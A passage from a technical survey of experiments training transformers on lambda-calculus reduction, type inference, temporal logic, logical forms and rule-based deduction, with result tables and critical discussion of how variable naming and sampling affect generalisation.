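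For the full-reduction task, the network wrote the normal form directly, which no network of fixed depth can do for all terms. Closed Boolean terms, however, can be evaluated with truth tables, which is easier than reduction. According to Flach and Lamb, the generator used at most five operators per expression, so a network that recognised the operators, such as L p L q @ @ p q p for "and", would need at most five lookups and no substitution. Truth tables are less useful for open terms such as "w and true", which has the normal form (w true) w because nothing is known about w.

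### Testing networks on other kinds of terms

A network that had learned the rule for one reduction step should be able to apply it to any term of a manageable length. Flach and colleagues therefore tested each network on the other sets as well. These are the one-step results with alphabetical names, in per cent:

| Trained on | Random | Closed Boolean | Open Boolean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
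| Random | 88.89 | 63.69 | 72.66 | 80.47 |
| Closed Boolean | 0.00 | 99.73 | 7.73 | 35.92 |
| Open Boolean | 0.04 | 80.01 | 98.82 | 63.79 |
| Mixed | 72.26 | 97.42 | 99.62 | 92.88 |

The network with the best score in the study, 99.73 per cent, did not reduce a single random term correctly. This may be partly because it was trained on closed terms and had never had to copy a free variable. A single reduction step consists mostly of copying the rest of the term, and one miscopied symbol makes the whole answer wrong. However, unfamiliarity with free variables cannot be the full explanation, because the network trained on open terms had seen them and still scored only 0.04 per cent. What these two networks learned works only on terms that look like encoded Boolean expressions.

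The network trained on random terms is a better test, because its training data had the fewest regularities to exploit. Its accuracy fell from 88.89 per cent on random terms to 63.69 per cent on closed Boolean terms, even though the Boolean terms are shorter on average. With random names, it fell from 69.30 to 22.17 per cent. The reduction step is the same in both sets, so this network's procedure also depended on the kind of term. Training on the mixed set helped a lot. That network did well on both Boolean sets and reached 72.26 per cent on random terms, which made up only a third of its training data.

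In full reduction, the results were as follows:

| Trained on | Naming | Tested on closed | Tested on open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Alphabetical | 82.75 | 15.85 |
| Open | Alphabetical | 92.21 | 97.70 |
| Mixed | Alphabetical | 96.20 | 93.28 |
| Closed | Random | 76.08 | 24.79 |
| Open | Random | 75.23 | 80.92 |
| Mixed | Random | 72.72 | 50.68 |
| Closed | De Bruijn | 82.20 | 20.20 |
| Open | De Bruijn | 90.02 | 97.02 |
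| Mixed | De Bruijn | 88.43 | 78.64 |

With alphabetical names, the network trained on open terms got 92.21 per cent of the closed terms right, while the network trained on closed terms got only 82.75 per cent. Flach and colleagues had expected closed terms to be easy because the answer is always true or false. They now think that having only two answers hindered learning, because a network can do fairly well by guessing between them from features of the input, so it never has to learn reduction. Open terms have many different answers, which leaves less room for guessing. The researchers also point out that the closed-term network was already at about 55 per cent at the start of training, roughly what one would expect from guessing.

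I find this account plausible overall, though "guessing" undersells a network that ends up far above 55 per cent.

A score of 82 per cent requires features that correlate with the answer, such as the outermost operator, since most "and" expressions are false. The random-name results also fit the account less well. With random names, the network trained on open terms scored 75.23 per cent on closed terms and the one trained on closed terms scored 76.08, a gap within sampling error. If open terms force a network to learn reduction, the advantage should remain when the names change. Another kind of error may be hiding it, because with random names an answer can have the right truth value but the wrong letters.

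The table leaves out the scores on the mixed test set. With random names, the network trained on mixed terms scored 76.58 per cent on mixed test terms, 72.72 per cent on closed ones and 50.68 per cent on open ones. The mixed set is half closed and half open terms, so its score should fall between the other two. The mixed test terms must therefore differ from the others in some way that neither version of the paper explains, and comparisons that involve them need some caution.

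### Why alphabetical names help

On random terms, alphabetical names beat both alternatives by about 20 points. One possible reason is that each alphabetical name indicates its binder's position. If the binders of a term are named a, b, c and so on in order, then c always belongs to the third binder. A network could learn this fixed link between letters and positions instead of matching each occurrence's name to a binder's, which random names require.

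De Bruijn indices also locate the binder, but reduction changes some of them. In λ ((λ 2) 1), the 2 refers to the outer λ. Reducing the application removes the inner λ, so the 2 becomes a 1 and the result is λ 1. Flach and colleagues attribute the lower one-step scores to this extra arithmetic.

They explain the gap between alphabetical and random names differently, saying that alphabetical order gives the network "more predictable outcomes". The decoder writes one symbol at a time, and after L a L b the next binder is quite likely to be c. Since a single wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong, more predictable letters could raise the score considerably even if the network is no better at finding binders.

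Both explanations predict the ranking in the table. An experiment could separate them by writing all outputs with de Bruijn indices and varying only the names in the inputs. The outputs would then be equally predictable, so any remaining advantage of alphabetical inputs would have to come from the network using the names as addresses. Flach and colleagues always changed the naming scheme of inputs and outputs together. They also never tested a network trained on one naming scheme with terms written in another, which would have shown directly whether it treats alpha-equivalent terms alike.

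In full reduction, transformers did almost as well with de Bruijn indices as with alphabetical names on closed and open terms, which surprised Flach and colleagues. This may be partly because short normal forms leave few indices to get right. It may also be because Flach and Lamb wrote every free variable as 0. In "if true then w else z", both w and z become 0, so the answer is correct whichever branch the network picks, whereas with named variables it has to pick the right one.

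The gaps might also shrink with more training. Accuracy on the random and mixed one-step sets had reached 69.30 and 67.84 per cent after 2.5 million examples, and was still rising when training stopped.

### The claim about attention

Flach and Lamb write that "the main reason we chose the model is for its self-attention mechanism". The journal article concludes that self-attention is "well-suited for capturing the dependencies between variables and functions" in the lambda calculus. Neither version includes an analysis of attention weights or a comparison with a network without attention, so neither shows whether a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, would have done worse on the same data. The scores are equally compatible with heads that link variables to binders and heads that link letters to places in the alphabet.

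### Pretrained networks and two calculi

Scholak, Pilault and Velez-Ginorio had earlier trained transformers on a different collection of lambda terms (*Towards Neural Functional Program Evaluation*, 2021). They used T5-Small (60 million weights) and T5-Large (770 million), two versions of a transformer already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Both are small by today's standards.

They generated programs in a typed calculus with truth values, lists and if-then-else, and translated each program into the plain lambda calculus. A program that evaluates to True in the typed calculus evaluates to \x0 -> \x1 -> x0 in the plain one, where the backslash stands for λ. All programs were closed and certain to terminate. The networks had to produce either the weak head normal form or the deep normal form. A term reaches weak head normal form as soon as it is no longer an application as a whole,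 so λy.(λx.x) y already counts as finished. Deep normal form also requires reducing the inside of the term, which gives λy.y.

The main networks trained on 90,000 examples for up to 100 passes. Scholak and colleagues then tested them on 500 programs at a time, either drawn at random from the same collection or chosen to differ from the training data. The scores for pretrained T5-Large, in per cent, were:

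| Test programs | Plain, weak head | Richer, weak head | Plain, deep | Richer, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 99.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Types not in training | 99.2 | 98.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| Two training programs combined | 89.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| More steps than in training | 68.6 | 93.0 | 75.8 | 96.0 |

Unfamiliar types had little effect on accuracy, even though the test types were rarer and more deeply nested than those in training. Applying one training program to another lowered accuracy by up to ten points. The largest drop came from longer reductions. For weak head normal form, training programs needed up to six steps and test programs up to 12, and accuracy in the plain calculus fell to 68.6 per cent. That drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about four points either way at that accuracy with 500 test programs.

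Accuracy fell far less on longer reductions in the richer calculus than in the plain one. The richer calculus uses one symbol where the plain calculus needs several binders, and results in the plain calculus were about 2.5 times as long. Scholak and colleagues found that accuracy falls once results exceed a certain length, but that result length does not fully explain the difference between the calculi. They suggest that a richer notation makes evaluation easier to learn, but say this needs more evidence.

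They also compared two ways of naming variables in the output. Input variables were always numbered in order, as x0, x1, x2 and so on. Output variables either kept those names or were renumbered from x0. They expected renumbering to be harder, because it adds an operation, but saw no clear trend. In the plain calculus, T5-Small scored 88.6 per cent with renumbering and only 59.8 with the original names. For T5-Large the scores were 99.0 and 98.4 on randomly selected programs, 89.2 and 92.8 on combined ones, and 68.6 and 65.8 on longer reductions.

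This comparison changes the outputs and leaves the inputs alone, which is half of the experiment missing from the later study. The T5-Small result supports the idea that predictable output names help, since fresh numbering always starts at x0 and counts up. The T5-Large results give it little support. Neither condition tests capture avoidance. Reduction to weak head normal form never goes inside a binder, so in a closed program the argument of each reduction step has no free variables to capture.

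### Where the two studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on training from scratch. When Scholak and colleagues replaced T5-Large's pretrained weights with random ones, accuracy on the plain calculus fell from 99.0 to 53.0 per cent. Even the much smaller pretrained T5-Small did better. Scholak and colleagues suspect that skills learned from natural language carry over to running programs, but did not test this. Yet Flach and colleagues reached 97.70 per cent on full reduction with a smaller network and no pretraining.

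The number of different training examples is probably a large part of the answer. T5-Large may have trained on as many as nine million examples, more than three times as many as the later networks, but these were the same 90,000 pairs repeated, while the later networks had about a million different pairs. A network with 770 million weights can fit 90,000 pairs without learning anything general, and pretraining may have made that less likely. Scholak and colleagues had generated a million programs, but they report no training run from scratch on all of them.

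The starting weights mattered too. With the default random initialisation of a common software library, T5-Large never got above 35 per cent, which suggests a difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the architecture can represent. Models trained from scratch scored between 53.0 and 58.1 per cent on randomly selected programs, a strangely narrow range across both calculi and both kinds of normal form. Guessing common results, such as truth values, might explain this, but the scores were still between 48.0 and 56.1 per cent on unfamiliar types, where those guesses should fail.

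The two studies also seem to disagree about closed terms, which were the harder case for full reduction in the later study but gave pretrained T5-Large little trouble. The guessing hypothesis may help explain this difference. The programs of Scholak and colleagues had many types and therefore many possible results, so a network would not have done well by choosing between two answers. But the studies also differ in pretraining, which could explain the same contrast.

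### Reduction without binders

In *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared single steps with full evaluation on tasks without variable binding. One task was adding 1 to a binary number. The recursive rule changes a final 0 to 1. If the final digit is 1, the rule changes it to 0 and repeats on the remaining digits. Small transformers with two encoder and two decoder layers learned this task almost perfectly.

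Zhang and colleagues altered the partly written output and its position information, and found that when numbers had their highest digit first, the networks copied the digits before the last 0, wrote a 1, and filled the rest with zeros. For 1011 this gives 1100, which is correct. But 111 has no 0 to turn into a 1, so the method should fail on numbers made up entirely of ones, and the networks got all such numbers wrong. Even the largest training set, the numbers from 1 to 131,072, contains only 17 of them. Adding copies of these cases to the training data helped, but one has to know the networks' shortcut to know which cases to add.

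The other task was to list the letters in a tree. Pre-order lists each node before its two subtrees, and in-order lists it between them. The input notation already had the letters in pre-order, so a network could produce the full pre-order listing by copying them from left to right and ignoring the brackets. In-order listing has no such shortcut. The networks learned full pre-order listing better than its individual reduction steps, but failed completely at full in-order listing. A high score on full evaluation, including the 97.70 per cent on Boolean terms, therefore does not show that a network has learned the steps and combined them.

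*Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025) reports strong generalisation beyond the training data on rewriting tasks, for a model whose modular design and modified transformer block incorporate part of the rewriting process.

Combinatory logic would allow a cleaner comparison with lambda terms. As *Control Flow Analysis for SF Combinator Calculus* (2015) explains, it can compute anything the lambda calculus can, but has no bound variables and so no capture or renaming. It needs only two constants, S and K, with the rules K x y → x and S x y z → x z (y z). The identity function is S K K, since S K K x → K x (K x) → x. A network still has to find the redex, copy arguments and put them in the right places, but it never has to match a name to a binder. If a transformer learned combinators much more easily than lambda terms of similar size, binding would be the likely cause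 of the difference. Flach and colleagues list combinatory logic as future work, but no such experiment seems to have been published yet.

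## Transformers trained on types, temporal logic and logical forms

Beta-reduction combines matching names to binders with a lot of copying, so a wrong answer rarely shows which of the two failed. Researchers have also trained transformers on tasks that test fewer skills at once:

| Task | Input | Output | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type inference | A lambda term | Its type | The right type |
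| Temporal logic | A formula about events over time | A sequence of events | Any sequence that makes the formula true |
| Logical forms | An English sentence | A formula with variables | The expected formula, in some versions up to renaming |
| Deduction | Facts, if-then rules and a query | True or false | The right label |

Type inference and logical forms involve bound variables, but the temporal logic and deduction tasks do not, so those tasks test only whether a network has learned what formulas mean.

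### Types

Miranda, Fulton and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Models for Type Inference in the Simply Typed Lambda Calculus*, trained a small transformer to read a term and write its type. Every binder in their terms has a label with the type of its variable. With T as the only base type, λx₀:T.x₀ is the identity function on things of type T, and its own type is T → T. The only free variable is x, which has type T. One of their examples, with its misprinted brackets corrected, is

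((λx₁:T.λx₂:T→T.x₂) x) (λx₀:T.x₀)

Its type follows in four steps:

1. The last x₂ in the first function belongs to the binder λx₂, whose label is T→T, so x₂ has type T→T.
2. The whole first function therefore has type T → ((T→T) → (T→T)).
3. Applying it to x uses up the first T and leaves (T→T) → (T→T).
4. Applying the result to the identity function uses up one T→T and leaves T→T.

Scope matters in step 1. If the body were x₁ instead of x₂, the label and the type of the whole term would both be T. The labels make the task easier than type inference in a language such as Haskell, where programmers can leave them out. The task is closer to what Selinger calls type checking, in which an algorithm receives all the labels and verifies that they fit together.

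Miranda and colleagues generated a random type and then a random term of that type. No type occurred in both the training and validation data, so the network could not score well by memorising whole answers. Its accuracy on validation terms was 99 to 100 per cent with each of three input encodings. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, had the biggest influence on training. With Adam, a common choice, accuracy on the training data never exceeded 31 per cent at the highest of three learning rates, but was 99 to 100 per cent at the lowest. Adafactor, another optimiser, reached 100 per cent in about two hours without tuning, while Adam needed almost 40 hours. Someone who tried only Adam at the high learning rate might have concluded that transformers cannot infer types.

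All the terms had the same depth, so the effect of term size on accuracy is unknown. Miranda and colleagues conjecture that their network would fail on deeper terms. Before training, they also renamed each term's bound variables in a fixed order, so a variable's name indicated its place in the term, much like the alphabetical names that helped Flach's networks. Each binder had a different variable name, so shadowing never occurred.

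Every term in the data is well typed, so the network could also work out the type of an application M N from M alone. In the example, it could ignore both arguments and still get the right answer. The term (λx₁:T.x₁)(λx₀:T.x₀) has no type, because a function that expects a T receives a T→T, but nothing in training required the network to notice this. A perfect score on this task is therefore good evidence that the network can match a variable to its label, at least when names are distinct, but it is no evidence that the network checks arguments.

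Some later work builds the typing rules into the system. In *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025), a language model chooses a sequence of typing rules that builds a program together with a proof that it is well typed, so the output is well typed whether or not the model has learned what types mean. *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably* (2024) expresses type inference as a series of attention steps that pass types through a program. This shows that suitable weights exist but involves no training on the task. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tests large language models on type inference.

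### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes how a system behaves over time, and engineers use it to specify hardware. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G a means that a is always true, F a that a is true at some point, X a that a is true at the next moment, and a U b that a stays true until b is true. A trace lists what is true at each moment and satisfies any formula it makes true. Traces are infinite, so people write them as a finite beginning followed by a finite part that repeats forever.

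Most formulas have many satisfying traces. For example, (a U b) ∧ (a U ¬b) is satisfied by any trace in which a is true and b is false at the first moment, and b is true at the second. The right half of the formula holds immediately because b starts out false, and the left half holds because a is true until b becomes true. The formula is also satisfied if a and b are both true at the first moment and b is false at the second.

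Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, trained transformers to write a satisfying trace for a given formula. Their main dataset joined up to eight patterns from a list of 55 that are common in practice. A conventional solver called spot supplied one trace for each formula, and the network trained on about 1.3 million such pairs. Hahn and colleagues then counted how often its answer was identical to the solver's and how often it was correct, in per cent:

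| Trained on | Tested on | Identical to solver's | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Patterns | 69.1 | 96.8 |
| Random formulas, size up to 35 | Same | 83.8 | 98.5 |
| Random formulas, size up to 35 | Longer formulas, up to 50 | 67.6 | 92.2 |
| Random formulas, size up to 126 | Patterns | 1.0 | 24.7 |
| Patterns | Random formulas, size up to 126 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

On the patterns, 27.7 per cent of the network's answers were correct but different from the solver's, even though training had penalised every such difference. If the network had only learned to imitate the solver, one would expect most of the traces that differed to violate the formula. The large share that were correct suggests that the network had learned something about what the formulas mean. Hahn and colleagues also found many correct answers that differed from the solver's in propositional logic, where the network had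 to find truth values that make a formula true. It matched the solver on 58.1 per cent of formulas and was correct on 96.5 per cent. For b ∨ ¬(a ∧ d), the solver set a to false and the network set d to false, which also makes the formula true.

Some of the differences are less impressive than this one, though. Writing b ∧ a instead of a ∧ b counts as different. So does writing only p at a moment where the solver's trace has "p or q", although the result is still correct. It is unclear how much of the 27.7 per cent comes from such variants. A useful baseline would be how often a small random change to the solver's trace leaves it correct.

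Hahn and colleagues also tested their network on 5,704 formulas that the solver spot had failed to solve within a minute, some of them twice as long as any in training. The network found a correct trace for 83 per cent of the formulas. Spot had given no answers for these formulas that the network's traces could resemble, but the formulas were made from the same patterns as the training data.

The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Hahn and colleagues see them as further evidence of semantics, because almost none of the correct answers were copies of the solver's. But most answers were wrong, even though "until" means the same thing in both datasets. Accumulated errors may partly explain this. The network trained on random formulas solved 81.8 per cent of the 55 patterns when given them one at a time. If it solved each of seven joined patterns independently at that rate, it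 would get all seven right about 25 per cent of the time, close to the 24.7 per cent in the table.

The learned procedure failed a test that Hahn and colleagues wrote by hand. The test joined four formulas, which required a to stay true until b ∧ c, until ¬b ∧ c, until b ∧ ¬c and until ¬b ∧ ¬c. A correct trace keeps a true while b and c go through all four combinations. One network's trace included only two of the combinations, and all the other networks also failed.

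The good results on longer formulas depended on the position encoding. Hahn and colleagues encoded each symbol's position as its path from the top of the formula's tree instead of its place in the string. In propositional logic, this raised accuracy on longer formulas from 75.7 to 86.1 per cent, while the two methods did equally well at training lengths.

Later work has extended the task. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis, 2024) reverses it, training networks to write a formula that describes given traces. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous signals, and trains transformers to recover a formula from a vector that represents its meaning. More than 85 per cent of their outputs were well formed, but networks trained mostly on simple formulas tended to write formulas that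 were too short. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) uses LTL to test a transformer designed to treat all names alike.

### Logical forms

Kim and Linzen introduced the COGS benchmark in 2020 to test whether networks can interpret new combinations of familiar words and phrases. The input is an English sentence and the output is its logical form. For "Mia ate a cake" the expected output has three parts, joined by AND:

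- eat.agent(x_1, Mia) means that x_1 is an eating event and Mia is its agent.
- eat.theme(x_1, x_3) means that x_3 is the thing eaten.
- cake(x_3) means that x_3 is a cake.

An implicit existential quantifier binds the variables. Each variable is numbered by its word's position in the sentence, counting from 0, so the variable for "ate" is 1 and the variable for "cake" is 3. Any two other distinct numbers would give an alpha-equivalent formula, but COGS scoring requires an exact match with the expected string.

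Networks did almost perfectly on new sentences of the same kinds as in training, but most published models scored close to zero on sentences with new structures. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) suspected in *ReCOGS* that the notation was partly responsible for the low scores. They trained small transformers of about four million weights from scratch and changed one detail at a time.

Wu and colleagues first deleted the "x" and the underscore from every variable, which leaves eat.agent(1, Mia) and loses no information. Accuracy rose from 74.4 to 91.9 per cent on the part of COGS where names seen only as subjects in training appear as objects. They point out that in the training data a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times but by "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. When a name belonged after the comma, the network had to overcome a strong tendency to write "x".

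The numbering caused a bigger problem with nested sentences such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted". Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have up to 12. Deeper sentences are longer, so they need variable numbers that never occur in training, and the vectors for those numbers are still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples and renumbered their variables, which trained the network on high numbers without adding deeper nesting. This largely eliminated the near-total failure on deep nesting, and the networks did far better than any previously published model.

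In the hardest part of COGS, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the plate burned"). The original score was 0.0 per cent. It rose to 18.6 per cent after the object was moved to the front in 5 per cent of the relevant training sentences, which links such phrases with low variable numbers. Adding sentences with phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" raised the score to 24.7 per cent, or to 82.7 per cent if these phrases had the same label in the logical form as "on the plate".

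Wu and colleagues conclude that the naming of variables mostly caused the failure. The 82.7 per cent is weaker support for this than it looks, because the added sentences contain modified subjects, the structure the test was supposed to withhold. The rise to 18.6 per cent is better evidence that notation matters, but it leaves most of the failure unexplained. Wu and colleagues also question whether the test is fair. A learner who has seen modifying phrases only on objects could reasonably infer that they belong only there.

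Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, gives variables random numbers. "Mia ate a cake" might become

Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)

An answer is correct if some one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the expected formula, regardless of the order of the parts. For example, table(46) AND sturdy(46) matches table(1) AND sturdy(1), but table(46) AND sturdy(7) does not, because it uses two variables instead of one. Scoring lambda terms requires the same test for alpha-equivalence.

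Random numbers made the task harder again. Transformers scored 4.5 per cent on modified subjects, and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, scored 13.4 per cent. When Wu and colleagues returned to numbers based on word position but kept their other changes, both types of network did much better overall. Position-based numbering had thus hurt the networks on long sentences but helped them elsewhere, by letting them use a word's position instead of tracking a variable. Random names also made the task harder in the experiments on beta-reduction.

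Another group had removed the variables from COGS, and scores rose a lot. In their notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)). Wu and colleagues explain that this means a zebra needs some zebra to walk, possibly a different one. The original formula uses the same variable in both places, so it correctly means that the zebra itself needs to walk. Some of the improvement came from no longer having to represent whether both mentions refer to the same zebra.

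Making networks deeper does not seem to solve the problem. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites an experiment in which transformers with up to 32 layers still scored near zero on the structural parts of the original COGS. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) analyzes the data, without training a network, to determine which expressions a learner must treat as the same kind of thing for the unseen combinations to follow from the training examples. For modified subjects, the learner would have to assume that noun phrases work the same way in subject and object position. The analysis takes such assumptions as given and leaves open how a network could arrive at them.

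### Deduction from rules

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic so simple that notation should hardly matter. Each problem has some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query, and the network has to say whether the query follows. If "frail" is a fact and there is a rule "if frail, then grumpy", then "grumpy" follows in one step. Forward chaining solves every such problem by applying rules to known facts until it proves the query or nothing new follows.

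Zhang and colleagues generated problems with up to 30 adjectives and up to six steps in two ways. "Rule-priority" sampling picks facts and rules at random and then computes which adjectives are true. "Label-priority" sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Both methods can produce every problem in the logic, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer, on hundreds of thousands of problems of each kind. These are its scores in per cent, by the number of steps needed:

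| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

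The network trained on label-priority problems was almost perfect on problems of that kind. On two-step problems of the other kind, its accuracy was close to the level of guessing, about 50 per cent. Training on both kinds improved accuracy on both, but accuracy on six-step problems fell back to 55.2 per cent when the label-priority sampling was slightly altered.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the architecture was not the obstacle by setting BERT's weights by hand, so that the first layer parses the problem and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training evidently found different weights that fitted the examples nearly as well.

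The trained network relied partly on the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules have more true answers. Among rule-priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7 per cent of the queries are true. Zhang and colleagues built a training set in which the number of rules did not predict the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. On such problems, the original network's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 per cent on label-priority problems, instead of 57.3. The rule count therefore explains part of the failure. Other statistics also carry information about the answer, and the number of problems that must be generated and discarded grows rapidly as more of these statistics are removed together.

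Networks do far better when they write out the steps. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on rule-priority problems together with the text of a forward-chaining run. It scored 100 per cent on new rule-priority problems and 99.9 per cent on label-priority ones. To write each piece of text, the transformer only has to apply one rule, which is the same operation in both kinds of problem.

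Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, asked whether a network can also learn to answer without written steps. They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers to the training data, which reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. They also trained the same network to write out the steps on request, and this helped most when it answered directly. Even so, their eight-layer network got 95 per cent of six-step rule-priority problems right but only 62 per cent of label-priority ones. Much deeper networks, with up to 128 layers, closed the gap between direct answers and written steps, but only for problems with no more steps than those in training. On longer problems, writing out the steps still worked better.

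Zhang and colleagues' construction shows that eight layers are enough for six steps. Vompa and Tammet do not know why the trained networks needed so many more. One clue is that their eight-layer network seemed to use more than one method. When each rule had a single condition, the answer became readable from the network's vectors after about log₂(n) layers for n steps, as if the network were merging "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". When each rule had three conditions, the network took about one layer per step, as in forward chaining.

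*To See the Unseen* (2026) trains transformers on rule-priority problems and studies how they handle symbols that are new to them. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers learned to follow chains of links step by step only when the training data included enough simple examples. With those examples, they also solved every longer test problem.

In all four tasks, success depended on notation and sampling as well as on the rule. György and colleagues give a simple case in which sampling alone decides the outcome. A network has to learn either "greater than" or "greater than or equal to" for pairs of 20-bit numbers. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million random pairs. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 520,000 random examples, any learning method will fail at least a quarter of the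 time on one of the two rules. Find-and-replace and capture-avoiding substitution are similarly hard to tell apart from examples if names rarely clash in the training terms.

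## Networks with variable binding built in

A conventional program can implement Selinger's six clauses in a few dozen lines of code, without any training examples. It reduces every lambda term correctly, even when names clash. If it reduces in normal order, it reaches the normal form whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A neural network is therefore of little use for beta-reduction, except as evidence of what networks can learn.

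Learning helps more when the rules don't determine the next step. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a lemma completes a proof, but trying every available lemma takes far too long. A network can rank the lemmas before the assistant tries them. The assistant still checks the result, so a bad ranking wastes time but never makes it accept a wrong proof. Similarly, in temporal logic, Hahn and colleagues' transformer found traces for most of the formulas on which a conventional solver timed out, and a program could check each trace.

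Between the evaluator and the plain transformer lie designs that supply some of the rules and leave the rest to training:

| Design | What the designers supply | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors for names | A vector for any new name | Equal treatment of names, scope, meaning |
| One stream per name | Equal treatment of names | Scope, meaning |
| Links from binders to variables | Scope | Meaning |
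| Latent recursion | The order of the steps, separate slots for names and values | Lookup and arithmetic |
| Spiking reducer | The whole reduction procedure | Nothing except temporary copies of symbols |

### Random vectors for names

An ordinary transformer learns a separate vector for every name in its vocabulary. Names that play the same role can get quite different vectors, and a name that never occurred in training has no useful vector. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) changes little in the transformer except how it represents names.

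Işık and colleagues gave each name a vector with two parts. The first part is learned and is the same for all names, so it can hold whatever applies to names in general. The second part is random and differs from name to name. It is redrawn at every training step, so the network cannot memorise that a certain vector means *a* and can use the random parts only to tell names apart. To output a name, the network computes a vector and picks the name whose vector is closest to it in direction. A new name needs only a new random part. In the temporal logic experiments, this part had five entries of 1 or −1, enough for 32 names.

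The two parts have to be the same length. Without the step that scales them, accuracy on a test with long formulas and unfamiliar names fell from 90.76 to 29.53 per cent.

Işık and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much a network's answers depend on names, which they call alpha-covariance. They rewrite one input with n different choices of names, run the network on each version, and translate the names in each answer back to the original ones. If u different answers remain, alpha-covariance is

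1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)

It is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if no two do. For a small case, suppose there are three names, a, b and c, and the task is to make a ∨ b true. Imagine a network that always sets the alphabetically first name to true:

| Input | Answer | Translated back |
|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b | a is true | a is true |
| a ∨ c | a is true | a is true |
| b ∨ c | b is true | a is true |
| b ∨ a | a is true | b is true |
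| c ∨ a | a is true | b is true |
| c ∨ b | b is true | b is true |

Two different answers remain out of six, so alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. All six answers are correct, but the score is below 1 because the measure tests consistency, not accuracy. The score is also lenient here, since the names alone decide which answer the network gives. If a and b were the only names, there would be two inputs, and the same behavior would score 0. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same number of renamings.

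In their main experiment, Işık and colleagues used random temporal logic formulas with up to five propositions. They renamed the propositions in the training data so that the names always first appeared in the same order in the answer, then tested on ordinary formulas. The renaming lowered an ordinary transformer's accuracy from 98.23 to 34.13 per cent. With random vectors, accuracy was 95.94 per cent, but an ordinary transformer reached 97.96 per cent when the researchers shuffled the names at every training step. All these networks had the same dimensions and were trained on nearly 800,000 formulas.

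Alpha-covariance gave the same ranking. For formulas with five propositions, it was 40.91 per cent for the ordinary network, 98.29 per cent with random vectors and 98.86 per cent with shuffling. Five names allow 120 renamings, and across these a score of 40.91 per cent means about 71 different answers per formula, while 98.29 per cent means about three.

Random vectors were more useful for names outside the training data. The networks were trained on formulas with up to five propositions and 35 symbols, then tested on formulas with up to ten propositions and 50 symbols. With random vectors, they reached 90.76 per cent accuracy in temporal logic and 77.70 per cent in propositional logic, only slightly worse than an ordinary network trained on formulas with ten propositions and clearly better than networks trained with shuffling.

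However, the advantage over shuffling in temporal logic largely disappeared once the training set included more formulas with no propositions or just one, with all the methods doing about equally well. According to *Names Don't Matter*, the original training set contained only one formula without propositions, and the network with shuffled names failed on almost all such formulas in the test. In propositional logic, random vectors still helped.

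Consistency was also much lower outside the training range. For temporal logic formulas with ten propositions, the network with random vectors had an alpha-covariance of 28.34 per cent, which means it gave about 86 different answers to 120 renamings of a formula. Random vectors make a network more likely to treat names alike, but do not guarantee it.

### One stream per name

The symbol-invariant transformer in *Names Don't Matter* does provide a guarantee. It makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each name that occurs in it. In the stream for a, every a becomes a token meaning "this name", and every other name becomes a token meaning "another name". Take the formula (a ⊕ b) ∧ c, where ⊕ is "exclusive or" and requires exactly one side to be true:

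| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| a | (this ⊕ other) ∧ other |
| b | (other ⊕ this) ∧ other |
| c | (other ⊕ other) ∧ this |

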